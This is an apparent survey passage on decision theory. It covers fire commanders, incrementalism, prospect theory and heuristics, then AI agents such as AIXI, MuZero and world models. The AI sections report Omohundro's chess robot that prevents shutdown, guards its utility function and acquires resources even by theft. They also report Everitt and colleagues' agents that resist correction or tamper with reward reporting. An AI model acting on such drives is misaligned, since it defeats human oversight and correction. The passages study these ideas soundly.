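After each decision, Hammond's agent discards the branches it can no longer reach and uses the freed time and memory to add detail to the rest before it decides again. Hammond illustrates the danger of skipping this step with a 2006 game in which Vladimir Kramnik, then the world chess champion, lost to the program Deep Fritz by overlooking a checkmate in one move. Kramnik said afterwards that he had first calculated the line five moves earlier and had rechecked it after every move. Hammond interprets this as Kramnik recalculating within the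 same mistaken model instead of revising it.

Hammond argues that satisficing belongs in the choice of a model. An agent may reasonably settle for a model that is detailed enough, but should then find the best option within it. The expected-utility rule still applies inside the model, but there is no guarantee about what lies outside it. The regress also remains, because choosing how much detail to include takes thought too.

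An estimate can stand in for details the agent knows it has left out, but not for possibilities it has never considered. Hammond interprets the story of Ulysses this way. The first sailors to pass the sirens' island saw only a short route and a long one, so they took the short one and died. Ulysses survived because the sorceress Circe warned him about the sirens and told him about the wax and the ropes before he set sail. Hammond accepts that nothing useful can be said about changes an agent has no model of at all, and his procedure is for agents who at least suspect that their tree is incomplete.

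## How people decide in practice

Nobody can carry out the five steps in full, so people must take shortcuts. Researchers have looked for these shortcuts by asking experts how they made difficult decisions, by studying how officials make policy, and by giving people problems to solve in the laboratory.

### Fire commanders

*Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground* (Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco, 1988) is based on interviews with 26 American fire officers about 32 difficult incidents. The officers had 23 years' experience on average. They described each incident from beginning to end, and the interviewers then drew up a timeline and asked what the officer had seen, known and considered at each stage. The interviewers counted a decision point wherever the officer could have acted differently, and found 156.

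The officers rarely thought they had been choosing between options. The interviewers checked that a decision point was real by asking what a foolish novice might have done, and sometimes by suggesting alternatives themselves. They then coded how the officer had arrived at his action. One fire, at an oil pumping station, is listed separately because it burned for a week and was unlike anything the local crews had seen.

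| How the officer arrived at the action | Other incidents | Pumping station | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognised the situation and knew what to do | 117 | 10 | 127 |
| Compared options | 10 | 8 | 18 |
| Devised a new option | 7 | 4 | 11 |

Officers compared options at fewer than 12% of the decision points, usually on a single consideration such as speed or safety. They made 78% of the decisions in under a minute. Klein and colleagues had thought it radical to predict that officers would consider only two options at a time, but even this prediction overestimated how often they compared options.

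They proposed the recognition-primed decision model instead. The commander recognises the scene as a familiar type, and so knows what he can achieve, which signs to watch, what should happen next and what the usual response is. If the match is good, he acts. If something doesn't fit, he imagines carrying out the response, then adopts it, modifies it, or rejects it and considers the next one.

One officer had to rescue a semi-conscious woman dangling from a sign support above a highway. He first thought of the standard harness, but it fastens from the front and she was face down. He imagined turning her over, saw that this would endanger her and his crew, and rejected the harness. He rejected a rescue strap for the same reason, and could think of no simple way to adapt it. Then he remembered the belts that firefighters use to clip themselves to ladders, which fasten easily from behind. He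 considered the options one at a time, without comparing them, in less than a minute.

The belt was too big for her, and she slipped through it and fell, luckily into the arms of a crew on a ladder below. The officer realised afterwards he could have tied a rope to her wrists, but ropes were no longer standard rescue equipment and he hadn't thought of one. He found an answer quickly by considering options one at a time, but he missed a simpler one, as people often do when they list possible actions.

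A commander's expectations also help him notice when he has misread a situation. Another officer led his crew into a burning house and sprayed what seemed to be the source of the fire. The water had little effect, and the house became very hot and strangely quiet. He couldn't explain this, but he ordered everyone out, and within a minute the floor collapsed. The main fire had been in the basement. He credited a sixth sense, but Klein and colleagues infer that he was reacting to the combination of the heat, the quiet and the water's weak effect, which didn't fit any fire he knew.

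The model resembles Simon's satisficing, since the commander takes the first option that seems good enough. It also explains that this option is often a good one because an expert's experience suggests it. The commander still has goals and traces consequences, but he doesn't set his goals before assessing the scene, and he considers only one action at a time.

These interviews can't show exactly what went on in the officers' minds. The officers were recalling events, sometimes years old, and people don't always know how they reached a decision. The coding relied heavily on inference, and the researchers did not formally test whether independent coders would agree. Klein and colleagues present the model as a hypothesis drawn from the interviews, not as something they had proved. They studied how the officers made decisions and did not assess how good those decisions were.

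The figure of 12% depends on what counts as a decision. By the count in the report's discussion, officers identified more than one option at only 28 of the 156 points, and compared options at 16 of those 28. So they compared options more than half the time when they saw a choice, but they seem to have rarely seen one. On the other hand, the study should have made comparisons more common, because the interviewers asked about deliberate comparison first and had picked unusually hard incidents.

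### Officials and small changes

Government officials usually have more than a minute to decide, but the political scientist Charles Lindblom argued in "The Science of 'Muddling Through'" (1959) that they don't follow the five steps either. He mainly disputed the first step, arguing that officials can't settle their goals before looking for the best policy, because they learn how much they value different things only by comparing actual policies.

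Suppose a city official is considering whether to lower the speed limit on one road. The change would add a minute to each trip and prevent about two accidents a year. She probably can't say in general how many minutes of delay are worth accepting to prevent one accident. She can still decide about this road, and when she does, she chooses a policy and a trade-off between delay and safety together.

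*Assessing incrementalism* describes a method that Lindblom called "successive limited comparisons". Officials compare a few policies that differ only slightly from the existing one, adopt one, see what happens and adjust it later. This saves work because they already know roughly how the existing policy performs. They ignore many possible consequences, but Lindblom thought every important interest had a watchdog that would protest if officials overlooked it.

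If officials have no agreed goals, they also need another way to judge whether a policy is good. The University of Utah's *"Muddling Through"?* summarizes the usual test as agreement among analysts on the policy itself, even if they disagree about its purpose. For example, one city council member may want the lower speed limit to improve safety and another to reduce noise.

This is a strong argument against writing down goals first, but a weaker one against utility functions. Von Neumann and Morgenstern also derive utilities from comparisons between whole outcomes, provided the comparisons are consistent. If the official accepts a minute's delay to prevent two accidents on one road but refuses the same trade on an identical road, no utility function defined over delays and accidents fits her choices. Lindblom's method has no step for checking whether her choices are consistent.

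Critics, including Yehezkel Dror in 1964 and Amitai Etzioni in 1967, objected that the method favours the status quo. An official who considers only small changes to the roads will never propose a railway. Lindblom replied in 1979 that a quick succession of small changes can transform a policy sooner than an occasional attempt at major reform. He also said he wasn't opposed to analysis, which he thought could support the method.

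His reply works best when small steps bring improvement and officials can undo the ones that don't. *Assessing incrementalism* points out that later research on path dependence, the way early choices restrict later ones, has challenged the assumption that officials can undo such steps. It is harder for a city to remove a road that people have built houses along than to repeal a speed limit. Limited knowledge and brainpower also don't always make people cautious. A politician who wants to look decisive in a crisis may take a large risk because she doesn't understand it.

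A different weakness in Lindblom's argument about watchdogs is that some groups are much better at being heard than others. He came to share this concern, and later argued that business elites dominated policy and discouraged ordinary citizens from thinking clearly about it. *Lindblom's lament* adds that he said very little about why governments so often change nothing.

*Incrementalism* (Bendor, 2015) concludes that Lindblom's criticism of comprehensive planning has held up well, and that the evidence for its assumptions about limited minds and conflicting preferences has grown stronger. The full method Lindblom recommended has almost disappeared, but its parts, such as searching near the current solution, adjusting repeatedly and combining the knowledge of many people, are widely used in computer science and operations research. Programs there often combine these parts with the standard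 account's rule for choosing, which is to pick the best option found so far.

### Prospect theory

In experiments, researchers can fix the options, outcomes and probabilities, so only the fourth step remains. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published prospect theory in 1979 to describe what people do in such cases. Their *Advances in Prospect Theory* (1992) extended it to gambles with any number of outcomes and to unknown probabilities. Collins's *Prospect theory* lists four features that distinguish the theory from expected utility: reference dependence, loss aversion, the reflection effect and probability weighting.

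Reference dependence means that people judge an outcome as a gain or a loss from some starting point, rather than by what they end up with. In 1979, Kahneman and Tversky asked one group to imagine being given 1,000 Israeli pounds and then choosing between another 500 for certain and an even chance of another 1,000. A second group imagined being given 2,000 and then choosing between losing 500 for certain and an even chance of losing 1,000. Including the money they started with, both groups chose between 1,500 for certain and an even chance of 1,000 or 2,000. Yet 84% of the first group took the certain amount, while 69% of the second group gambled.

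People also dislike a loss more than they like a gain of the same size. If losing a dollar matters twice as much as winning one, an even chance of losing $100 or winning $110 is worth 0.5 × 110 − 0.5 × 200 = −45, so a person would refuse it. Tversky and Kahneman estimated in 1992 that losses count 2.25 times as much as gains for a typical participant. Counting losses double explains the refusal that Rabin considered, but it doesn't lead to his strange consequence, because the same person would still accept an even chance of losing $1,000 or winning $2,100.

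People who avoid risks when they stand to gain often seek them when they stand to lose, a pattern called the reflection effect. In the 1979 experiments, 80% of participants preferred a sure 3,000 to an 80% chance of 4,000, although the gamble is worth 3,200 on average. When the amounts were losses, 92% preferred the gamble, although its average loss was larger. Prospect theory explains this partly by diminishing sensitivity, meaning that the difference between 3,000 and 4,000 seems smaller than the difference between nothing and 1,000. A fourth thousand therefore adds little to the appeal of a gain or the pain of a loss.

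People don't weight outcomes in proportion to their probabilities when they choose. With Tversky and Kahneman's estimates for gains, raising the chance of a prize from 0.9 to 1 adds 0.29 to its weight, while raising it from 0.3 to 0.4 adds only 0.05. A prize with a 1% chance has a weight of about 0.055, more than five times its probability, which helps explain why people buy lottery tickets. Overweighting a small chance of a large loss similarly encourages them to buy insurance.

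Under the theory, a choice can depend on what someone is used to. Suppose the fast road gets the commuter to work 10 minutes early if it is clear and 30 minutes late if it is jammed, while the slow road gets her there on time. In this example, a gain of x minutes is worth √x, a loss of x minutes is worth −2√x, and the probabilities are unweighted.

- If she thinks of arriving on time as normal, the slow road is worth 0. The fast road is worth 0.7 × √10 − 0.3 × 2√30, or about −1.1, so she takes the slow road.
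- If she is used to arriving ten minutes early, the slow road is a certain loss worth −2√10, or about −6.3. The fast road is worth −0.3 × 2√40, or about −3.8, so she takes the fast road.

The roads, the probabilities and the arrival times are the same in both cases, so a utility function defined over arrival times can justify either choice but not both.

Experts in a field also depart from the standard rule. Tversky and Kahneman asked 156 money managers to choose between bets on how much the Dow Jones index would change by the next day's close:

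| | Below 30 points | 30 to 35 points | Above 35 points | Chose it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | $25,000 | $25,000 | $25,000 | 68% |
| Bet 2 | $25,000 | $0 | $75,000 | 32% |
| Bet 3 | $0 | $25,000 | $25,000 | 23% |
| Bet 4 | $0 | $0 | $75,000 | 77% |

The managers chose between bets 1 and 2, and then between bets 3 and 4. The two problems differ only in the first column, so, as in Allais's paradox, independence requires anyone who prefers bet 1 to prefer bet 3. Yet 53% chose bets 1 and 4. In a similar test with bets on a football game, 46% of 98 Stanford students made the corresponding choices, even though one in ten, picked at random, was paid according to a choice they had made.

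The 1979 findings have held up well. In *Replicating patterns of prospect theory for decision under risk* (2020), Ruggeri, Alí and colleagues gave the original problems to 4,098 people in 19 countries. They changed only the currencies and amounts, and had everyone answer every question. The results matched the original ones for 94% of the questions and for 12 of the 13 comparisons that Kahneman and Tversky had used to test the theory, although some effects were weaker. Answers varied between countries and between individuals, so the theory describes a common tendency rather than how everyone chooses.

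### Revising beliefs

People also depart from the fifth step, sometimes by paying too much attention to new evidence and sometimes by paying too little.

When the fast road is jammed on only one morning in 20, a jam report from the traffic announcer should raise the commuter's credence in a jam to 0.30. Someone who ignores how rare jams are might say 0.8, because the announcer reports 80% of them. Psychologists call this base-rate neglect. In a 1973 experiment, Kahneman and Tversky gave participants descriptions of people said to be drawn at random from a group of engineers and lawyers. They told some participants that 70% of the group were engineers, and others that 30% were. One description gave no clue to the person's profession, so the probability that the person was an engineer was still 70% or 30%. Participants in both conditions typically answered 50%.

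Ward Edwards found the opposite error in the 1960s. His participants knew that a bag contained either 70% red and 30% blue poker chips or the reverse, with equal probability. Suppose someone draws 12 chips, replacing each one, and gets eight red and four blue. The probability that the bag is mostly red is then about 0.97, because the odds are (7/3)⁴, or about 30 to 1. People typically said between 0.7 and 0.8. Edwards concluded that they needed between two and five observations to change their minds as much as one observation should have.

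In 1992 Dale Griffin and Tversky proposed that people make both errors because they respond mainly to how striking the evidence is and too little to how reliable it is. Eight red chips out of 12 isn't a striking majority, so people underestimate how much it proves. A vivid description of a person impresses them even if it is a poor guide to his profession. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* mentions two further errors that would fit an agent who doesn't look hard at its sources: overlooking a source's bias and ignoring evidence against one's own opinions.

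The wording of a problem greatly affects how often people get it right. In 1995 Gerd Gigerenzer and Ulrich Hoffrage found that people gave the correct Bayesian answer 16% of the time when the problem used percentages and 46% of the time, still less than half, when it used counts. This suggests that many people can combine a base rate with new evidence but don't recognise that a problem in percentages calls for it. To use counts, the commuter can picture 1,000 mornings. The road is jammed on 50 of them, and the announcer reports 40 of those jams. It is clear on the other 950, and he wrongly reports a jam on 95. So a jam report is right on 40 mornings out of 135, or about 30% of the time.

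### How far ahead people plan

Board games let researchers study the third step, because the rules determine every possible consequence. The psychologist Adriaan de Groot found that chess grandmasters pick a favourite move and explore it more and more deeply instead of examining every move. Klein's officers did something similar when they tested a single rescue in their imagination. It remained unclear whether experts look further ahead than weaker players, partly because chess is too complicated for researchers to estimate how deeply someone has planned.

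In 2023, Bas van Opheusden, Wei Ji Ma and colleagues used a simple game to study how far ahead people plan. Two players take turns placing pieces anywhere on a board of four rows and nine columns, and the first to get four in a row wins. There are 36 possible opening moves and about 1.4 million ways to play the first four. The researchers fitted a program to each player's choices. The program explores the most promising moves first, discards poor ones and sometimes overlooks a feature of the board. They then used the fitted program to estimate how many moves ahead the player was looking.

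Better players planned further ahead, both in the laboratory and in games that more than a million people had played on a phone app. The fitted programs also predicted how long players took to move and where they looked. These checks matter because planning depth can't be observed directly, and a player who evaluates positions better could seem to be looking further ahead. The results show that practice can help people plan further ahead, at least when the rules are fixed and they can learn from many games, but not that a good player of this game would plan further ahead in her career.

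### Are the departures mistakes?

Some departures from the procedure are hard to defend. Someone who gambles when a choice is described in terms of losses, but plays safe when the same choice is described in terms of gains, is responding to the wording. Someone who learns that 70% of a group are engineers, and nothing else useful, also makes an error if she puts the chance that a randomly chosen member is an engineer at 50%, whatever her goals. It is less clear that people who choose bets 1 and 4 are making an error, since they may be following a rule such as Buchak's.

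Omohundro suggests that evolution makes animals rational only in situations their ancestors often faced. He describes a bird that attacked its reflection in a shiny car bumper for hours a day over a month. Driving off rivals had helped its ancestors, but they had never encountered reflective bumpers. He thinks human irrationality likewise appears mainly in situations that were uncommon during our evolution. If so, a rule that fails in a laboratory may still work well elsewhere, and testing it on realistic problems would show whether it does.

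In 1999 Jean Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein did this with 20 sets of real data, on subjects ranging from school dropout rates to the fertility of fish. The task was always to judge which of two items scored higher, for example which of two schools had the higher dropout rate, using clues such as attendance. They compared several methods:

- Take-the-best checks the clues one at a time, starting with the most reliable, and decides by the first that distinguishes the two items.
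- Tallying counts how many clues favour each item and treats all the clues as equally important.
- Multiple regression, a standard statistical method, calculates the best weight for every clue.

Each method learned from half of the items in a data set and then made predictions about the other half.

| Method | Clues used on average | Correct on the data it learned from | Correct on new data |
|---|---|---|---|
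| Take-the-best | 2.4 | 75% | 71% |
| Tallying | 7.7 | 73% | 69% |
| Multiple regression | 7.7 | 77% | 68% |

Regression did best on the data it had learned from but slightly worse than the simple rules on new data. It had to estimate many weights from a few cases, so it overfitted, a problem that also appeared in Jiang and colleagues' planning experiments.

The differences are small, and regression was at a disadvantage because the researchers had reduced each clue to a yes or no, discarding information it could have used. Its weights would also become more accurate with more data. Take-the-best needs data too, to rank the clues, so it saves effort when someone makes a judgment but not necessarily beforehand. And judging which school has more dropouts is only part of a decision, since it doesn't involve weighing a small chance of disaster against a likely benefit. Someone who decided about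 the mushroom by its single most reliable clue would ignore those stakes.

### When to trust intuition

Klein admired expert intuition, while Kahneman had spent much of his career documenting its errors. In 2009 they published a paper, subtitled "A Failure to Disagree", on when people should trust expert intuition. They agreed on two conditions. The situation must be regular enough that the available signs reliably indicate what will happen, and the person must have had a good opportunity to learn those signs, through long practice with prompt and clear feedback. They also agreed that confidence isn't enough, because people can be just as confident when neither condition holds.

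Experienced firefighters often meet both conditions, since burning houses behave in similar ways and a commander soon sees whether the water is working. People who pick individual shares or make long-range political forecasts usually don't, because the outcomes are too hard to predict from anything they can observe. In these fields, Kahneman and Klein did not expect experience to produce reliable intuitions, even in people skilled at other parts of the job.

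The fire at the oil pumping station fits their account. Chiefs from six small towns faced flames more than 50 feet high, with no water on site and little foam. They had decades of experience, but none of them had fought such a fire, so they had no familiar response to try. They argued for two days and then set aside the third just to plan. The consultants they brought in had dealt with fires of that size and saw at once what to do.

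The commuter only partly meets the conditions. She finds out every morning how well her chosen road worked, but if she always takes the slow road, she learns nothing about the fast one. After ten years she might be very good at predicting when the slow road will be busy and still be confident, wrongly, that the fast road is usually jammed.

### Does following the steps help?

Decision analysts help people carry out the steps deliberately, by writing down their objectives, options, probabilities and utilities and calculating which option is best. It is hard to measure whether this leads to better results, because a good decision can turn out badly and nobody sees what would have happened otherwise.

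Some early experiments suggest that the benefit of training in analytic strategies depends on time. Klein and colleagues cite two studies, by Rouse in 1978 and by Zakay and Wooler in 1984, in which the training improved performance when people had enough time. Neither study found evidence of a benefit when time was short. In two other experiments, by Howell in 1984, time pressure made people less able to apply even their own decision rules.

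Larger trials have tested medical decision aids, such as booklets and videos, which set out a patient's options, describe the likely results and often include questions about which results matter most to her. In 2017 Dawn Stacey and colleagues reviewed 105 randomised trials of these aids with about 31,000 participants. Compared with usual care, the aids raised patients' scores on tests of knowledge by about 13 points out of 100, and patients who were given probabilities were about twice as likely to judge the risks accurately. Patients also seemed more likely to choose what fitted their own values, though the evidence for this was weaker. The reviewers found no sign that the aids harmed patients' health, but did not show that they improved it. Most of these aids don't calculate an expected utility, so the trials are better evidence for listing options and learning the probabilities than for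 doing the calculation.

Klein and colleagues thought that training fire commanders, who have to act within seconds, to compare several options could be counterproductive, and that they would gain more from practice in assessing a wide range of fires. They also predicted that people under time pressure would either ignore a computer system that listed options or make worse decisions with it, but would make better decisions with one that gave them a clearer picture of the situation.

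## How AI systems carry out the steps

Omohundro expected AI systems to follow the procedure much more closely than people do, because a program can inspect and rewrite itself. Unlike evolution, a self-improving system would look for its weaknesses before anything exposed them.

Omohundro starts from the premise that everything an agent does uses space, time, matter and free energy (energy available to do work). He calls anything that uses these resources up without benefiting the agent a vulnerability. Examples include circular preferences and credences that allow a Dutch book. An agent that repairs a vulnerability in itself has more resources left for its goals. He concludes that neural networks, theorem provers and evolved programs would all become expected-utility maximisers if they kept improving themselves.

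### Self-protection and the pursuit of resources

If an AI system does maximise expected utility, it may behave in similar ways whatever its goal is. Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, gives the example of a chess robot whose utility is the number of games it wins against good players. Suppose, with invented figures, that the robot expects to win 1,000 more games if it keeps running and none if someone unplugs it, and that it puts the chance of being unplugged at 10%. Its expected utility is 900. Making sure that nobody can unplug it would raise this to 1,000, so the robot should do so if it gives up fewer than 100 wins in the process. This is true even though its designers never told it to survive.

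The robot has a similar reason to protect its utility function. If an engineer changed the function to reward checkers as well, the robot would later divide its time between the two games and might win only 500 games of chess, which is a loss of 500 under its present function. More computing power and money would help it win more games, so it should acquire them, even by theft if that works best. It should also use its resources efficiently. If another gigabyte of memory would add three wins when used for openings but only one when used for endgames, the robot should move memory from endgames to openings until the two gains are equal.

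Omohundro calls these tendencies drives and expects agents to act on them unless their goals explicitly oppose doing so. His chess robot is dangerous because its utility function covers only chess. He also describes exceptions, such as a very poor system that accepts payment to add a marketer's products to its goals.

### Will AI systems maximise expected utility?

The chess robot example shows that a harmless-looking goal could lead to harmful behaviour. It is harder to show that most advanced AI systems would behave this way. People have goals and can improve their own reasoning, yet many barely try, and few devote their lives to acquiring resources. One reply is that people can't rewrite their brains. Another is that rationality is only a means, so someone who gives up a little of it for pleasure may be choosing well. This prediction then depends on AI systems having simpler goals than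 people and much more control over their own design.

An agent may have a reason not to become a maximiser. Suppose a household robot follows a collection of rules that nobody has turned into a utility function. If it writes a utility function that leaves something out and then maximises that function, it may sacrifice the missing item for a tiny gain elsewhere. In a study by Bond and colleagues, students failed to name about half of their own objectives, so such an omission is quite possible. A cautious robot might keep its inconsistent rules and accept the small losses they cause.

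*Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (Bales, 2023) rejects all three premises of the argument that advanced AI will behave as if it maximised expected utility. One premise is that an agent that violates the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms is exploitable. This is false for the continuity axiom. An agent that violates it may pay a penny to avoid a risk, however small, but that is not a guaranteed loss.

Another premise is that advanced AI will avoid exploitation. Bales points out that many company boards decide by majority vote, which can produce circular preferences, and that companies survive fierce competition anyway. Swindlers usually rely on false information or superior knowledge, and consistent preferences don't protect against either. Making a system consistent also takes effort that engineers could use to teach it about financial markets instead. Suppose a system prefers A to B, B to C, and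 C to A. If it builds a successor without circular preferences, the successor may pay to give up C for A, which the original system considers a change for the worse.

The last premise is that we could predict a system's actions if we knew that it maximised expected utility. But any behaviour maximises some utility function, as the dispute over redescribing outcomes showed, so we would also need to know something about the system's goals. Bales accepts a weaker conclusion, that the risk of exploitation will probably push AI systems closer to expected-utility maximisation, mainly in common situations and in situations where somebody is likely to exploit them.

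### Predicting behaviour without knowing the goal

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, assumes that an agent maximises expected utility and asks what we can predict if we know nothing about its goals. He models this ignorance by drawing the utility function at random, without favouring any outcome over another. He counts an agent as more powerful if it can bring about a wider range of probability distributions over outcomes.

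Tarsney proves that a random agent is more likely to take one path than another if the first leaves open every lottery that the second does, and some others too. This supports part of Omohundro's prediction, because an agent that survives could usually do nothing and get the same result as if it had been destroyed, and it has other possibilities as well.

Most real choices open some possibilities and close others, and Tarsney proves that no measure of power can predict every such choice. In his example with four outcomes, one path lets the agent rule out any one outcome, leaving equal chances of the other three. The other path lets it give any one outcome a chance of 1/2, leaving 1/6 for each of the rest.

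| Agent's utilities | Rule out one outcome | Favour one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Three outcomes worth 1, one worth 0 | 1 | 5/6 |
| One outcome worth 1, three worth 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

Agents that are easy to please take the first path, and agents that are hard to please take the second. We can't say which path offers the kind of power most agents would want without knowing which type of agent is more common.

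The prediction is stronger for an agent with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. An agent with almost any goal would find such power attractive, unless it had to give up a lot to get it or its prospects were already excellent. Tarsney thinks we can predict much less if future AI systems instead share the world with many rivals, as people do. His results are about what to expect before we know how a system was trained, since he doesn't claim that engineers will produce random goals.

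### Changing one's own utility function

Omohundro assumed that an agent would protect its goals. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) shows that whether it does depends on how it evaluates the future. In the paper's example, a chess program discovers a bug that lets it replace its utility function with one that always returns 1.

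Suppose the program currently earns an average reward of 0.5 per step and has a discount factor of 0.9, so its future is worth 0.5/(1 − 0.9) = 5. After the change, every step would score 1 by the new function, for a discounted total of 10. But the changed program would no longer choose its actions to do well at chess. If it then earned only 0.1 per step by the original function, that function would value its future at 1. Whether the change looks good depends on which function the program uses to judge it.

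| Type of agent | Judges the future by | Expects its later actions to follow | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | the utility function it will have then | its present or its changed policy | changes its function to one that is always satisfied |
| Ignorant | its present function | its present policy, even after a change | is indifferent to changing itself, and may do so by accident |
| Realistic | its present function | the policy it will have then | makes only changes that do no harm by its present function |

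Everitt and colleagues prove a theorem for each type of agent. The story of Ulysses illustrates the difference between the hedonistic and the realistic agent. A hedonistic Ulysses would sail unbound, because staying on the sirens' island is best by the preferences he would have there. A realistic Ulysses would have himself tied to the mast, like the sophisticated planner.

A realistic agent can still be unsafe. If its designers gave it the wrong utility function, it will resist their attempts to correct it. It may also remove its own tendency to explore if exploring lowers its expected utility. The theorem covers only changes to the agent itself, so the chess program might still tamper with the software that reports who won. The theorem also assumes that the agent knows which of its actions will modify it.

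### AIXI

In 2000 Marcus Hutter, one of Everitt's co-authors, described an agent that carries out the whole procedure in any environment a computer could simulate. He called it AIXI. It uses the same kind of formula as Omohundro's, with the utility function and the prior both filled in. The utility of a sequence of inputs is the sum of the rewards it contains. The prior probability of the sequence is based on

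Σ 2^(−ℓ(q))

where the sum covers every program q that would produce those inputs in response to the agent's actions, and ℓ(q) is the program's length in bits. Each program is a hypothesis about how the world works, and shorter programs get more weight.

Suppose the commuter's past reports fit two programs. A 20-bit program produces a clear road every morning, and a 30-bit program produces a jam every seventh morning. AIXI gives the shorter one 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times as much weight. At the first jam, AIXI discards the shorter program because its output no longer matches the reports. This update is conditionalisation. AIXI considers every computable hypothesis, so it can't omit the truth if the truth is computable. To choose an action, it works backwards through every sequence of actions and inputs up to its horizon.

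No computer can run AIXI, because no algorithm can determine for every program whether it will ever produce its next output. Hutter also described a version that limits programs to a given length and running time, but its computing time doubles with every bit added to the length limit. With a limit of 100 bits, it would consider about 10³⁰ programs at each step. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard (2015) argues that definitions of AI should use only finite sets, which are enough for a finite universe. Finite sets would avoid the mathematical problems of infinity, but the number of hypotheses would still be huge.

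AIXI's behaviour also depends on the programming language used to measure each program's length. In 2015 Jan Leike and Hutter showed that a badly chosen language can make AIXI follow almost any routine that brings some reward. In such a language, a very short program describes a world where all rewards stop permanently if the agent departs from the routine. AIXI therefore never departs from the routine and never gathers the evidence that would refute the program. Similarly, a commuter who believed that a single trip on the fast road would jam every road forever would never take it and discover the mistake.

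A computable world can't contain AIXI, so AIXI has no accurate hypothesis about a world that includes it. Everitt and colleagues observe that agents designed as if their actions could never affect themselves are typically of the ignorant type.

In 2011 Joel Veness and colleagues built a rough approximation of the theoretical agent AIXI. They replaced the set of all programs with a family of simple predictors and sampled possible futures instead of examining them all. Their agent learned tic-tac-toe, a simplified poker and a version of Pac-Man in which it saw only part of the maze.

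### Planning with a learned model

Later systems use neural networks to learn a model of their environment. MuZero, which DeepMind published in 2020, learned Go, chess, shogi and 57 Atari video games without receiving the rules. The third version of Dreamer, by Danijar Hafner and colleagues, learned more than 150 tasks with the same settings, including finding diamonds in the video game Minecraft without human examples.

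| Step | MuZero | Dreamer |
|---|---|---|
| Set goals | Designers supply the reward, such as a win or a game score | Designers supply the reward |
| List actions | The game fixes the list, and a policy network suggests which moves to examine first | The task fixes the list |
| Trace consequences | A dynamics network predicts rewards and later situations, and a value network estimates what lies beyond | A world model generates imagined futures during training, and a critic network estimates what lies beyond |
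| Choose and act | A tree search examines many lines of play and picks the move it explored most | An actor network, trained on the imagined futures, picks an action without searching |
| Update the world model | Training on recorded games adjusts the networks | Training on recorded experience adjusts the networks |

MuZero plans before each move, while Dreamer does most of its planning during training and then acts from a learned policy, much like a habit. Dreamer imagines only 15 steps ahead, although its discount factor of 0.997 corresponds to a horizon of about 333 steps. Its critic therefore has to estimate the rewards beyond those 15 steps, much as Hammond's subjective evaluations stand in for branches cut from a decision tree.

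MuZero's model learns to predict only rewards, values and good moves, not what the screen will look like. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) makes the general point that a model needs to capture only the properties relevant to its purpose. A learned model's errors can still accumulate. More search time helped MuZero much less in Atari games than in Go, and its developers suggested that the Atari model might be less accurate.

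Both systems simplify the fifth step. They adjust one set of networks rather than keeping credences in rival models, so they can't calculate what an observation would be worth. Instead, they explore by adding randomness to their choices. The two-day commuter tried the fast road to learn from it, whereas MuZero might try it by chance.

### Whether every competent agent needs a model

Many AI systems have no separate component for tracing consequences. Designers call them model-free, because training adjusts their actions directly. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that an agent of this kind must still contain a predictive model if it is good enough at a wide enough range of goals. They make these assumptions:

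- The environment has finitely many states and at least two actions, and the agent can get from any state to any other.
- The next state depends only on the present state and action, with probabilities that never change, and the agent always observes the full state.
- The agent doesn't choose at random.
- For every goal made up of at most n successive sub-goals, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

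Anyone who can observe what the agent does when given different goals can then estimate each transition probability P with an error of at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The proof uses either-or goals for the agent. Suppose an observer asks the commuter either to put on a blue scarf and then find the fast road clear on at most k of 100 trips, or to put on a red scarf and then find it clear on more than k. If the road is clear with probability 0.7 on each trip, red is the better choice for every k up to 69, and blue is better from 70 on. The observer can raise k until she switches to blue, and so learn that the probability is about 0.7 without asking her what she believes.

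With P = 0.7 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most 22 percentage points when n is 11, 7 when n is 101, and 2 when n is 1,001. The guarantee is weak for rare events. If P is 0.001 and n is 101, the error may be almost five times P, so a capable agent could be badly wrong about the probability of an unlikely disaster.

Agents that pursue only immediate results are an exception. Richens and colleagues prove that an agent's choices can be optimal for every goal that concerns only the next step and still reveal nothing about the transition probabilities.

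They also tested a simplified version of their method in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Their agent failed completely at some goals, which breaks the last assumption, but the method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error. The error fell as the agent learned to achieve longer goals.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that see only part of the state and to agents that choose at random. For agents that randomise, δ has to be below one half, because a commuter who tossed a coin to choose between the two scarves would have at least half the best possible chance of success, yet the observer would learn nothing about the road from the choice.

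Savage's theorem also lets us infer an agent's beliefs from its choices, but those beliefs may be false. Richens and colleagues can infer facts about the environment, because an agent that was wrong about those facts couldn't succeed so often. However, their result shows only that the agent's behaviour contains enough information to reconstruct a model of the environment, not that the agent uses this information to plan.

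### Language models that don't act on what they know

A language model is a neural network trained to continue text. Developers turn one into an agent by letting it act in a loop. A user states a goal, the model writes a plan, software carries out the plan, and the results go back to the model. The model can describe all five steps, but this design does not guarantee that its actions will follow from its description.

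Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2026) tested this in *LLMs are Greedy Agents* with a game in which the model repeatedly chooses one of several buttons, each with its own unknown average reward. They mainly used Google's Gemma2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network) and checked some results on Llama3 and Qwen2.5.

The upper-confidence-bound rule is a good strategy for such games. It scores each button by adding a bonus to its average reward so far, and the bonus is larger for buttons the player has pressed less often. The bonus is a rough substitute for the value of information. The researchers told the largest Gemma2 model to write out this rule, calculate the scores and act on them. It played 64 games of 50 steps. The researchers counted a calculation as correct if it identified the right button, and an action as greedy if the model chose the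 best button it had tried so far even though another scored higher under the rule.

| | Greedy action | Best action by the rule | Other action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct calculation | 58.1% | 21.6% | 10.6% |
| Wrong calculation | 7.2% | 0.6% | 2.0% |

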